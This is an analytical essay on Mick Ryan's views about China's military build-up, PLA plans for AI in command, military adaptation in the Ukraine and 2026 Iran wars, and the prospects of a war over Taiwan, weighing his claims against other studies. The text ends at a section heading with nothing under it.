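# Mick Ryan on China, great-power military competition and the AI race

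## Mick Ryan's work and his account of China's military build-up

Mick Ryan is a retired major general of the Australian Army who writes on strategy, military technology and war. In 35 years of service he deployed to East Timor, Iraq and southern Afghanistan, worked as a strategist on the US Joint Staff in the Pentagon, and commanded the Australian Defence College, which educates the country's officers. He left the regular army in February 2022, the same month he published *War Transformed*, a book on great-power competition and future conflict. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine nine days after the book came out. Ryan has since written *White Sun War* (2023), a novel about a war over Taiwan, and *The War for Ukraine* (2024).

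Ryan is now senior fellow for military studies at the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, and a non-resident fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. He also publishes a newsletter, *Futura Doctrina*. The Lowy Institute lists him as a strategy consultant to several defence and security companies, which it does not name, so he has a commercial interest in his subject. That interest is relevant to his calls for more military spending. It matters less for his description of China's forces, which relies mostly on figures from the Pentagon and research institutes.

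Ryan's central claim about China is that it is building modern forces so quickly, and in such numbers, that the United States and its allies can no longer count on better equipment and training to beat it. Chinese officers describe the same build-up as a move through three stages of technology.

### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Chinese Communist Party. Xi Jinping, who heads both the party and the Central Military Commission that commands the PLA, wants a "world-class" force by the middle of the century. In 2020 he described the path to it as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, explain that each stage builds on the one before,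 though in practice the stages overlap. Mechanization means acquiring modern weapons until the PLA matches other major militaries in number and quality. Informatization means connecting those weapons and collecting digital data from them. Intelligentization means adding AI, which such a force needs to manage the vast amounts of data it produces, speed up decisions and run some of the weapons.

The PLA calls the kind of war that would result "intelligentized warfare." Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, describes Chinese officers debating whether the change will amount to a revolution. They expect AI and human officers to share command, each making up for what the other lacks. The idea has official standing, and Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, traces it to the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a text from China's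 National Defense University. Mayer interprets the text to mean that AI should speed up centralized command, not give junior officers more discretion.

The PLA wants all this to speed up its kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. Wang and colleagues collected many examples of the research.

- **Sensing.** Researchers are working on software that recognises which mode an enemy radar is operating in, which would help a crew to judge whether the radar is merely searching or guiding a weapon.
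- **Deciding.** Two writers from an air defence brigade propose an "order dispatch" system that works rather like a ride-hailing app. Nobody assigns a weapon to a target in advance. Targets go onto a live list, software estimates what each available weapon could do to them, and the system gives out the jobs.
- **Striking.** A swarm of cheap drones would divide up the targets among its members and attack together, in numbers too large for the defences to stop.

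### Scale, production and pace

Ryan and Clint Hinote, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, wrote *The Character of Future War to 2030* (Hinote and Ryan, 2024) for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technology and security. The paper ranks China above Russia as a threat in scale, technological sophistication, resources and pace of development. Hinote and Ryan write that the PLA is at least as large as the US military in many areas. Its navy has the world's largest fleet of surface warships, and its stock of deployed nuclear warheads is growing rapidly. They concede that nobody can assess the Chinese defence budget with full accuracy.

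Hinote and Ryan also say that China has developed and fielded new technology at a speed without precedent in the past 80 years. That period includes the whole Cold War, so the claim implies that China has moved faster than the Soviet Union, which went from its first atomic test in 1949 to launching the first satellite in 1957. They offer no measurement for the comparison, so it is best read as a judgement.

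Hinote and Ryan rely more on the Soviet comparison in their argument about numbers. Late in the Cold War, nearly a million NATO soldiers with 11,000 tanks faced 1.1 million Warsaw Pact soldiers with 29,000 tanks in Central and Northern Europe. The United States could offset that imbalance with better technology and training. Hinote and Ryan think this approach will fail against China, because many new Chinese weapons and sensors are nearly as good as the best American ones and China is fielding them in vast numbers. China would also be fighting near home. They argue that superior quality still matters when the two sides are roughly equal in number, but cannot guarantee success against a force as large as the one China could commit. They expect rich countries to field millions of robotic systems alongside hundreds of thousands of people in uniform.

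China would need production to sustain such a force. In *The West's Intellectual Deficit in Modern War*, an essay in his newsletter, Ryan (2025) cites a CSIS finding that China takes about seven years to get from a stated requirement to a delivered weapon, against 16 in the United States. If those figures hold, China could complete two programmes in the time America needs for one, and its engineers could apply lessons from the first to the second. He adds that four of the world's ten largest defence conglomerates are Chinese, and that China's output of aircraft, armoured vehicles, drones and munitions "probably" exceeds that of most Western nations combined. His caution is warranted, since he gives no output figures for those weapons.

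In a commentary for CSIS, *China's Military Display and Its Indo-Pacific Message*, Ryan assessed the large military parade China held in Beijing in September 2025. He wrote that most of the equipment was newer in design than its equivalents in many Western forces, and that China had built it without relying on Russia or other foreign suppliers. This suggested to him that China could sustain a long war. He thought China might achieve "military supremacy in the Pacific and beyond" well before 2049, the date by which Xi wants a world-class military. This is a bold forecast to base on a parade, and it is in tension with his warning in the same piece that parades don't show how well a military can fight.

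Little of this depends on the idea of intelligentized warfare. Before the parade, Chinese state media ran headlines about the "high degree of intelligentization" of the units taking part, but Ryan's commentary does not use the word. He singled out a drone mounted on the rear deck of an infantry fighting vehicle, which he took as a sign that the PLA had learned from Ukraine. He does discuss Chinese doctrine elsewhere. The Runway, an Australian air force website, summarises his ABC News article on "systems destruction warfare", the PLA's idea of winning by breaking the networks that hold an enemy force together. His newsletter essay mentions Chinese interest in "neurocognitive warfare", a term he takes from a Pentagon report. But Ryan does not favour the PLA's vision of AI sharing command. In a 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *War*, he expected machines to take on more tactical decisions but said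 that he would be "deeply concerned" if computers began to make the key decisions about strategy and operations.

### A force that has not fought

China has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. In *China is Learning About Western Decision Making from the Ukraine War*, Ryan calls that invasion disastrous and recounts how Deng Xiaoping used the army's poor performance to overcome generals who were resisting modernization. The PLA has since had to learn from other countries' wars. Hinote and Ryan trace this practice to the Falklands War in the early 1980s. As a recent commercial example, they note that by August 2024 Chinese companies were selling uncrewed attack boats that closely resembled Ukraine's.

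Study is a poor substitute for experience, and some Australian analysts think the PLA's reputation goes well beyond the evidence. *Be alert to China's military weaknesses*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, argues that Western analysts consistently overrated Soviet and Russian strength and are now making the same mistake with China.

Ryan accepts most of the facts behind this objection. His parade commentary lists untested weapons and personnel, officers who rise mainly through loyalty, persistent corruption, and a national will to fight that nobody can gauge. The disagreement is over how much these weaknesses matter. They count most against the claim that Chinese weapons approach American quality, because that claim rests on designs and specifications. They matter much less to claims about ship numbers or production times. The argument from mass could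 hold even if quality proved much worse than expected, since an army with mediocre officers and three times the missiles would still be a serious opponent.

### How far the PLA has got with AI

The PLA's hopes for AI are easier to document than its achievements. Wang and colleagues reviewed public statements by senior officers and more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in Chinese military and state media and in 16 journals where PLA researchers publish. They acknowledge that they could see only an abstract or summary of some journal articles, and that the articles were too recent to judge their importance by citation counts.

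Wang and colleagues found that Chinese studies of AI in weapons far outnumber studies of AI in logistics. But the practical results that Chinese units report are in logistics, where the army, navy and air force all use AI to help run warehouses. In the PLA's publications, they found "only conceptual discussions" of faster decision-making and cooperating swarms, with no concrete applications or publicised outcomes.

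That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, since an army has good reason to publicise its warehouses and keep quiet about its targeting software. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that researchers had tested swarm software on real aircraft, with one operator controlling more than 200 drones. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports that Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul reviewed thousands of PLA purchasing requests and concluded that the programme is further along than most observers assume, with prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support. Prototypes are still some way from weapons that troops have trained with. The PLA appears to have moved past theory in several areas, but outsiders cannot tell how far.

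Wang and colleagues also doubt that AI will speed up every link of the kill chain equally. Existing systems are good at spotting and classifying targets, but choosing what to do in a confused battle requires a reliable internal model of how the world works, which they thought the systems of late 2025 lacked. AI has advanced quickly since then, so this part of their assessment may not hold.

A second obstacle, the shortage of data, may be harder to overcome. Chinese researchers complain that they have too little real-world data on complex air combat and underwater conditions. They are trying to make do with simulated data and algorithms that need fewer examples. Wang and colleagues think the best sources would be exercises or combat, but the PLA has seen almost no combat for more than four decades, which hampers both its software and its officers.

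Other countries' wars can fill some of the gap, at least by supplying arguments. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reported on a commentary in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, about the US-Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026. The commentary described the campaign as the first to use AI through the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing results. It called this a "turning point" and urged the PLA to integrate AI faster, beginning with systems that track an enemy in real time and predict its intentions. The commentary fits the pattern Ryan describes, in which the PLA watches a foreign war and uses it to press for change at home, but it is not evidence of Chinese capability.

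### Commanders and machines

China's plans for military AI would be less worrying if its officers were simply overestimating the technology. Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, set out to test that possibility in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* He reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed the military use of AI, and the most common application was decision-making, with 40 articles.

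He found the writers well aware of the dangers. They discussed weapons escaping control, biased training data, enemy deception, and machines acting too fast for political leaders to follow, so that a crisis escalates by accident. By contrast, Wang and colleagues at RAND saw relatively little about escalation or uncontrolled AI in their later material and suggested that these might be blind spots. The two studies cover different years and different kinds of publication, and technical papers on radar and swarm control are unlikely to discuss crisis stability. Takagi's evidence strongly suggests that the PLA has thought about the problem.

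The writers in Takagi's sample want to press on with AI because they expect it to produce new forms of war in which today's difficulties may no longer matter. They compare these difficulties to the horse manure in London's streets in the early twentieth century, which seemed an insoluble problem until the motor car arrived. They also like the saying that first-class armies design wars while second-class armies respond to them. Takagi does not say whether they will be proved right. He recalls the air-power theorists of the 1920s, who wrongly expected bombing alone to win wars, and the German officers who worked out armoured warfare while tanks were still primitive and then defeated France in 1940. The PLA knows the risks of AI but could still expect too much of it.

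The PLA has long doubted its own officers, so how much command to give the machines is an open question. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Xi has meanwhile been removing its most senior officers. On January 24, 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's top general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Only one general now sits on the Central Military Commission with Xi. More than 100 senior officers have been purged or have gone missing since 2022, according to CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*.

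Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, connects the purges with the turn to AI. In his account, Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes that machines can make up for them, which is close to what Bresnick and his colleagues inferred from the purchasing records. Lim compared this with what the PLA tells its own members, using keyword searches of more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Articles stating that the human commander keeps the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of that rise reflects the paper's growing coverage of AI, since articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years. The share of AI articles that stated the principle rose only from about 5 to 6 per cent. The counts do show that the PLA has not dropped the principle as its enthusiasm for AI has grown.

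Lim reports almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders with AI. Takagi's reading of the same newspaper suggests that opinion was less settled, since some 2023 articles predicted a final phase in which AI dominates battlefield decisions and argued that it had a good chance of surpassing most commanders. A keyword search for statements about final authority could easily miss such speculation. Both men also rely on an official newspaper, which shows what the leadership allows in print but little about what officers believe.

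Lim's argument is stronger on data. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to report that his unit is ready when it is not. Decision-support software that draws on readiness reports, logistics returns and personnel records will take in this false information, while systems that work mainly from sensors, such as those for tracking submarines, will be largely unaffected. False reporting would therefore make the tools meant to compensate for weak commanders less reliable. The party leadership knows that false reporting happens, and regulations the commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". Yet in roughly 57,000 articles on AI, command or party control, Lim found none that linked the pressure to misreport with the quality of the data that military AI would use.

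Lim infers this mechanism from how such systems work, and he has no example of a Chinese system failing because of it. If he is right, the problem would extend beyond software. Ryan's warnings about China assume that its army can learn from its own exercises and from the war in Ukraine, but an army whose officers are afraid to report failure will struggle to learn with or without AI.

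## AI, autonomous weapons and the race to learn faster

Ryan thinks the ability to learn matters more in war than AI or drones. In his view, an army that spots a change early, works out a response and spreads it quickly will get more from ordinary equipment than a slow army gets from the best. *Fast Following* (Ryan, 2026), a report for CSIS, describes modern war as a contest of learning in which lessons spread within weeks.

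Ryan argued the case at length in *Adaptation War* (November 2025), published by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which also published his paper with Hinote. In *Adaptation War* he discloses that he advises SCSP, the American drone maker Skydio and Beaten Zone, an Australian fund that invests in defence companies. His complaint about an "obsession with drones" does not promote Skydio's product, though an army that followed his advice would still buy a great many drones.

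### Levels, phases and speed

Ryan describes adaptation at three levels. Tactical adaptation happens on the battlefield, when a unit finds that something has stopped working, changes it, and tells neighbouring units and whoever trains its replacements. Strategic adaptation happens in ministries, headquarters and factories. One of Ryan's main examples is Ukraine's long-range strike force, which barely existed in February 2022. Ukraine announced a rocket drone in August 2024, two cruise missiles that December, and in January 2025 a drone that could carry a 250-kilogram warhead more than 2,000 kilometres. International adaptation happens when countries pass lessons to each other.

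He also separates three phases. Before a war, an army has time to experiment but limited money and plenty of bureaucracy, and it has to maintain its existing skills while exploring new ones. The transition to war is short and mostly a change of mindset. Ryan's example is the US Navy, whose habits of learning, built up since 1898, helped it recover from Pearl Harbor and then learn faster than Japan. The transition is easier for an attacker because it picks the date. During a war, the fear of defeat speeds everything up.

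Ukrainian drone units often update their software daily and change their tactics every week or two, while Russia changes its battlefield tactics every two or three months. Ryan got these timings from interviews with Ukrainian military personnel in 2024 and 2025. The interviewees were well placed to know, but they gave impressions rather than measurements, and their country was fighting for survival. Ryan placed both China and the United States in the peacetime phase, so Ukraine's pace is a poor guide to how quickly either would change.

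Ryan criticises Western forces for the gap between recognising a problem and getting a solution to the troops, along with the methods and units needed to use it. In the Lowy Institute's *Modern war and the systemic learning deficit in Western military institutions* (2026), he illustrates this with two radar planes. In 2023 attackers struck a Russian A-50 on the ground near Minsk, 200 kilometres from the Ukrainian front line. The US Air Force had three years to learn from that attack, but in March 2026 it lost a similar aircraft, an E-3, which it had parked in the open at a Saudi base about 700 kilometres from Iran.

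*We Need to Do Better* (Ryan, 2026) also describes an exercise held in Germany in April and May 2026, in which a smaller team of Ukrainian drone operators destroyed an American armoured brigade over several assaults. Exercise results depend heavily on the rules, but it is hard to dismiss such a heavy defeat of a modern brigade in the fifth year of the war in Ukraine.

It is less clear whether faster learning wins wars. In his report for SCSP, Ryan acknowledges that Russia has learned a great deal since 2022 but gained little on land. It held about 7 per cent of Ukraine before the full-scale invasion and had taken only another 12 per cent by mid-2025, with two to four times Ukraine's casualties. At sea, where Russia was slower to respond, uncrewed boats helped Ukraine reopen its export route. The likely explanation is that when both sides learn quickly, their gains largely cancel out, so any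 advantage depends on how much faster one side learns than the other.

Size matters too. Ryan notes that Russia spreads new tactics and weapons through its forces faster than Ukraine can, even when Ukraine thought of them first. China, which has far more factories than Russia, might not need to learn first either. At the end of the report, Ryan says all this is "quite possibly" a revolution in military affairs, but admits that he has no definitive proof.

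### The Shahed and its copies

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian drone that can fly up to 2,500 kilometres and explodes on its target. Russia began firing it at Ukraine in autumn 2022. The Ukrainians sent out mobile gun teams, linked their detection systems and set up regional centres to coordinate the defence. A group of analysts now travels between air defence command posts collecting lessons, which go into each update of the network's software.

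According to Ryan's Lowy Institute paper, by late 2024 Ukraine had interceptor drones that cost $1,000 to $5,000 and could stop about 70 per cent of incoming Shaheds. Each Shahed cost roughly ten times as much as the drone that brought it down, whereas a Patriot interceptor missile costs over $3 million. Russia responded in 2025 with larger warheads, changing routes and 3,000 to 5,000 long-range drones a month. It also built faster, higher-flying versions, which pushed Ukraine back towards expensive missiles. Ukraine kept making the cheap interceptors and had built 100,000 by early 2026.

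The Shahed's design and the defences against it then spread. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American forces used a one-way attack drone called LUCAS, which the Pentagon acknowledged was reverse-engineered from the Shahed. Iran soon began firing Shaheds at cities and American bases around the Gulf, and Ryan says more than 200 Ukrainian specialists went to the region to help shoot them down.

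He calls this "fast following". The Lowy Institute's *Fast following* defines it as letting an adversary pay for an innovation and risk its failure, then copying it and improving it faster than the adversary does. By that standard the United States followed rather slowly, since LUCAS first saw combat more than three years after Russia began using the original.

A Russian lesson about evading interceptors could reach China through Russian drone factories. Suppose a Russian unit finds a height at which interceptors are less effective, and engineers modify Russia's version of the Shahed to fly there. In the SCSP report, Ryan writes that China "appears" to have helped Russia design drones and build large plants to make them. Ukraine has accused China of sending citizens to work in Russian drone factories so that they can bring the knowledge home. Chinese engineers who learned of the modification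 could copy it, and China's more than 3,000 makers of counter-drone equipment and components could start working on ways to counter it.

Each step is plausible, but Ryan does not trace any particular lesson from the Ukrainian front to a Chinese unit. If drone tactics last a week or two, a specific tactic will often be outdated before the PLA can train anyone to use it. Ryan quotes the American strategist Joseph Collins, who warned that lessons about technology from a single war tend to have a very short life. Methods, such as Ukraine's habit of feeding analysts' findings into every software update, would keep their value, but they are harder to copy than hardware, especially for an army whose officers hide their failures.

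### How much of a bloc?

More broadly, Ryan argues that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now form an "adversary learning and adaptation bloc". They have no formal four-way alliance, but he thinks their agreements have created a market in military knowledge that each can draw on. The evidence in the SCSP report varies widely between pairs of countries.

| Partners | What Ryan documents | What he infers |
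|---|---|---|
| Russia and North Korea | North Korean troops arrived in October 2024 and at first attacked in large groups with little support. By February 2025 they were coordinating with drones and artillery. | Lessons from the fighting have probably reached troops training in North Korea. |
| Russia and Iran | Iran supplied thousands of drones. Russia supplied electronic warfare equipment and doctrine. | Iran's mixed drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 drew on Russian methods. |
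| Russia and China | The two hold joint bomber patrols and naval exercises, and cooperate in space. Chinese institutions study the war closely. | China helps with drone design and production, and learns from Russian experience in return. |
| China with Iran or North Korea | Ryan gives no example of a direct exchange of military lessons. | Lessons can pass between any members of the bloc. |

Every exchange he describes involves Russia. That looks more like three partnerships with a common member than a bloc, and China would have to rely on Russia or its own observation to find out what Iranians and North Koreans have learned. Much of the exchange is also ordinary arms trade. North Korea may have shipped as many as 9 million artillery and rocket rounds to Russia in 2024, which helped Russia enormously but probably taught neither country much.

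Ryan writes in the summary that when one member learns, "all of them can learn", which is reasonable. In the findings at the end of the report, he makes the stronger claim that all of them do learn. That would need evidence he does not have, and it is hard to reconcile with his own chapter on why armies find learning so difficult.

Ryan acknowledges that the partnerships have limits. Russia stood aside when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. China has sent no troops to Ukraine and does not recognise Russia's territorial gains there. Ryan also mentions allegations that Chinese hackers broke into Russian military databases to learn about the war. If the allegations are true, China badly wants lessons from the war, but Russia is not sharing everything China asks for.

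In 2024 Ryan and Hinote warned against treating these four states as a single axis, and that advice has held up better than describing them as a "bloc". Ryan's own recommendation that the United States and its partners target the weaker links makes sense only if the ties between the four are weak enough to break.

China can collect lessons from four wars at once, but it may be the weakest of all at acting on them. In *Adaptation War*, a short summary for his newsletter, Ryan lists four obstacles: rivalry between the services, corruption, distrust between Xi and the PLA, and a demand for political conformity that may discourage commanders from trying anything new.

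### What AI adds

Ryan sees uses for AI in planning, wargaming and targeting, but in his Lowy Institute paper he is most interested in its less discussed use as a "learning accelerant". His main example is OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 front-line drone crews. It has collected two million hours of footage since 2022, which developers use to train models that recognise targets, study tactics and judge which weapons work. In March 2026 Ukraine opened its training data to several AI companies at once.

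His second example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built with the Pentagon. It combines data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources and identifies possible targets for commanders. In its first ten months of supporting Ukraine, Maven went through more than 50 rounds of improvement, or about one every six days.

Ryan thinks AI brings little advantage if an army simply adds it to existing routines. In the SCSP report he cites Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-term strategic assessment for decades and held that the important contest was to find the best concepts and organisation for using technology that already existed. One example is Ukraine's Delta system, a shared digital map on which anyone with the app and a connection can mark an enemy position. Delta would have achieved much less if only headquarters could see the map, or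 if Ukraine had not formed drone units able to act on it.

Even so, Ryan's best figures make the technology look more important than he allows. He credits AI guidance with raising the success rate of small piloted attack drones from 30–50 per cent to 80 per cent. A crew that used to need two or three drones for each hit now needs an average of 1.25. Few changes in doctrine would save that many drones. Ryan says that OCHI "is not AI for targeting", but he presents this improvement in hitting targets as a result of the investment.

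Ryan could fairly reply that the models depend on thousands of crews sharing their video, which is an organisational achievement. But that makes his ranking hard to test, because when an AI system consists largely of pooled battlefield experience, we can't cleanly separate the effect of the learning from the effect of the AI.

### The test in Iran

The 2026 war on Iran comes closest to a test, because the United States had the most advanced targeting software in the world but, by Ryan's account, had failed to learn from Ukraine. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November 2026, reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. On this evidence, AI changed the opening of the war a great deal, since better promotion rules or a bolder culture probably could not have produced that pace without the software.

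It helped much less with what followed. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If these reports are right, the targeting process outpaced the people responsible for checking its information, which is the kind of failure Ryan would predict.

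The loss of the E-3 and Iran's refusal to give in also fit his argument. Ryan's Lowy Institute paper treats that refusal as the main political lesson of Ukraine that the Trump administration had missed.

The war therefore supports a weaker version of his claim, that an army that learns badly can waste the advantage AI gives it, but it does not show that learning matters more than AI. *PLA Daily* drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same campaign when it called for faster integration of AI.

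### Can the human limits hold?

Ryan would leave the large decisions, about strategy and the conduct of campaigns, to people. The largest of these is whether to use nuclear weapons, so under his rule AI would never control them. He also describes the contest with China and its partners as intellectual rather than technological, which suggests that officers should hand little of their thinking over to software.

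But Ryan also believes the faster side tends to win. A country that holds back to preserve human judgment may therefore lose to one that does not. He acknowledges in the SCSP report that it "remains uncertain" how much human oversight can survive under Ukraine's plans to replace soldiers with autonomous systems.

Pressure toward autonomy is strongest at the tactical level, where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. The most obvious remedy is a drone that can finish its attack alone. Another is a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, which stays under human control because it has no radio signal to jam. Both sides use fibre-optic drones, though these were still a small share of all drones in 2025. Full autonomy is one of several responses to jamming, so armies have somewhat more choice than talk of an AI arms race suggests.

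At higher levels of command, the danger is that human control becomes a formality. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people share the work, so each has longer than that, but an officer who approves AI-generated options all day will check them less carefully and get little practice at producing his own. Ryan's rule would still technically be met, because a person made the decision. To preserve what he cares about, an army would have to deliberately slow some decisions and train officers to plan without the software. Ryan does not say how much speed he would give up to do this.

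The nuclear limit should be easier to keep. A state whose missiles can survive a first strike gains little by deciding in seconds, and a mistake would be catastrophic for everyone. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No comparable agreement covers conventional command, where Lim thinks Xi's distrust of his generals is already leading the PLA to rely more heavily on machines.

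### American and Chinese adoption

The United States has moved quickly in 2026, at least in combat. In July three Corsairs, uncrewed boats made by the American company Saronic, struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. US Central Command called the strike the first operational use of American autonomous surface vessels in combat, as quoted in WorkBoat's *The future of naval warfare isn’t coming*. The subtitle of Ryan's July 15 piece, *The Corsair Strikes*, presents Corsair and LUCAS as lessons from Ukraine that America was applying against Iran.

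The strike was a less demanding test than it sounds. A maintenance facility cannot move, and StrategyPage's *Surface Forces* (2026) reports that F-18s, F-35s and attack helicopters supported the boats. An analysis from CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls sea drones "weapons of desperation", or at best a cheap way to enlarge a force. It points out that American forces carried out most of their attacks on Iranian ships with air-launched cruise missiles, which cost perhaps five or six times as much as a sea drone but are faster, harder to stop and more destructive. The argument is strong for a navy that can afford the missiles, but it weakens in a long war, when they may run out.

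Senior American officers agree that change is urgent but stress different things. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, emphasised the technology in September, saying that AI and autonomous systems were changing the character of war (Stassis, 2026, *US military must adapt as formations will be ‘hunted’ by autonomous systems*). A month later David Petraeus, a retired general, came closer to Ryan's position. He welcomed the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command but called for "revolutionary institutional change" (Livingstone, 2026, *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war*). A new command does not guarantee that change, since the armoured brigade that lost in Germany belonged to the same military that was using LUCAS against Iran.

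China is harder to judge because no PLA unit has used its AI prototypes or drone swarms in combat. Everyday military use of AI in China and the United States is more similar than the rhetoric suggests. The PLA's reported results are mostly in logistics, and in 2025 most American military AI work was in decision support, intelligence processing, maintenance and training.

The United States has its clearest lead in experience. Maven, LUCAS and Corsair have all been used in war, and their makers have learned things that trials would not have revealed. China leads most clearly in manufacturing, so it can study a cheap drone that others have proved in combat and then build it in quantities the United States would struggle to match. In a short war, experience would probably matter more, because neither side would have time to copy much. The longer the fighting lasted, the more China's factories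 would matter, and the more the result would depend on whether the PLA could learn from its own mistakes.

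## How a war over Taiwan could start and what might deter it

Ryan thinks Xi might attack Taiwan because he misjudges how the island and its friends would respond, even if a better-informed leader would hold back. The Chinese Communist Party claims self-governing Taiwan as part of China, and Xi refuses to rule out taking it by force.

### Xi's motives and Putin's mistakes

In his 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Ryan described the Chinese Communist Party as "hell-bent" on taking Taiwan and Xi as an ageing leader concerned with his legacy and a fourth term. He expected these pressures to come together in the second half of the 2020s. He also thinks a war between the United States and China would be about which is the world's leading power, and that countries rarely give up that position without a hard fight.

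Every leader of the People's Republic has wanted Taiwan, so that desire alone can't explain why a war would come now. Ryan's argument also depends on misjudgement, and his model for it is Vladimir Putin. Before invading Ukraine, Putin wrongly assumed that its government would run away, that its army was no better than in 2014, and that NATO would react as weakly as it had to his seizure of Crimea. A Chinese leader who decided to invade Taiwan would be making much the same guesses about the island's government, its army and the United States.

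Ryan gives trade little weight as a safeguard against war. He notes that Europe's economies were closely linked before 1914, that the American North and South traded heavily before their civil war, and that European governments expected their energy purchases to restrain Russia. These cases show that trade does not guarantee peace, but they don't show that it has no effect, because they leave out any wars that trade prevented. China imports much of its energy by sea, so a long war would badly hurt it, but that only restrains a leader who expects the war to be long.

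### What slow decisions taught Beijing

Ryan wrote in a 2024 essay that perhaps the most important lesson China can take from Ukraine is how Western countries make decisions about war. He was writing during the debate over whether Ukraine could use Western weapons to strike deep inside Russia, and the essay suggests that Xi might get the wrong idea from watching such decisions.

He was blunter in the interview, recalling that some Biden administration officials had considered even towed artillery escalatory, though Russia was already using everything it had. He thought this caution slowed the supply of weapons and kept Ukraine from exploiting Russia's defeats in late 2022.

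Allied delay would hurt Taiwan more than it hurt Ukraine. Ukraine has land borders with friendly countries and could keep fighting while its allies argued, but Chinese forces might cut Taiwan off within days. If Xi expects Washington to spend the first weeks deliberating, he may conclude that he can win before it decides.

Ryan cites work at CSIS that found Chinese researchers studying the war in Ukraine at every level, from national policy to tactics. That doesn't show what Xi has concluded, and Ryan calls the learning "potential". Beijing could also have learned caution from the war, since Western countries did eventually arm Ukraine and Russia has suffered enormous losses for little land.

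The Falklands War supports both readings. Ryan thinks it is one of the closest parallels to a Taiwan campaign, and he stresses how hard it was for Britain to send forces a long way against modern missiles, as anyone coming to Taiwan's aid would have to do. But Argentina's rulers seized the islands believing Britain would not fight for them, and they lost the war.

### What the novel can and cannot show

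Ryan explored a war over Taiwan in his novel *White Sun War*, in which foreign tripwire forces feature prominently. These units are too small to stop an invasion, but their presence means an attacker would probably have to fight their home country too.

The fighting involves drones and other new systems. Discussing the book with War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, Ryan said that soldiers used to be the masters of their machines but would now have to work as partners with them, and that their training does not prepare them for this.

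The novel ends with the unveiling of a secret weapon, an odd choice for a writer who insists that superweapons don't win wars. When the ChinaTalk interviewer pressed him on this, Ryan replied that the weapon was one of five elements in the ending, alongside cyber operations, drones, and fighting on land and in the air. The weapon also works by deception, giving people a false picture of the weather rather than changing it.

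The interviewer found another passage more powerful, in which an officer reflects that deaths in Afghanistan were far enough apart for a unit to mourn each one, while in Taiwan dozens or hundreds die every day.

Fiction is good at making a planner notice that an army's customs for grief, or its habits of command, depend on a war being small. But it isn't evidence of whether a tripwire would deter China or a deception would fool it, because the author decides both outcomes. The book is best read as a list of problems to test in exercises and wargames.

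### Fighting on land, and surprise

Ryan argues that a Pacific war would be decided in the strip within 1,000 kilometres of the Eurasian mainland, running from Vladivostok to Tasmania. The strip contains jungles and cities as well as sea, and the politicians who would have to end the war live there. He disagrees with the common view that it would be a naval war, because forces would travel through the open ocean but would have little reason to fight for it.

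This correction is useful for an invasion, which would end with fighting in streets and hills, but it applies less well to a blockade. At the end of December 2025, the PLA practised blockading Taiwan's main ports in an exercise called Justice Mission 2025. In a real blockade, ships, aircraft and missiles might decide the outcome before any soldier landed.

Ryan also rejects the idea that satellites and drones have made the battlefield transparent. He served in Afghanistan, which he calls the most heavily watched battlefield in history until Ukraine, and says his side was still regularly surprised. In 2025 Russian troops pushed 20 kilometres through the Ukrainian line north of Pokrovsk, despite the drones overhead. He expects AI to help armies deceive their enemies as well as detect them.

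A landing on Taiwan would be much harder to hide than either of those examples, because China would have to gather many ships and troops. But China might still hide the purpose of the buildup and the date of the attack. *China Is Rehearsing More Than Amphibious Landings* (Wang, Bernardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that recent Chinese exercises practise concealing a large amphibious force as well as moving and supplying it. Frequent drills also make it harder to tell the next exercise from the start of a war.

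Even a few days of doubt could delay Taiwan's preparations. Defense Priorities' *Target Taiwan* (2025) sets out a plausible sequence in which China strikes with missiles, aircraft and drones and lands troops immediately afterwards, before Taiwan has fully called up its reserves or mined its harbours. The first wave would leave most of its heavy armour behind, so China could use many civilian craft that cannot put tanks ashore. *Target Taiwan* argues that China might still win without surprise, but only after a tougher fight.

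### Could China take the island?

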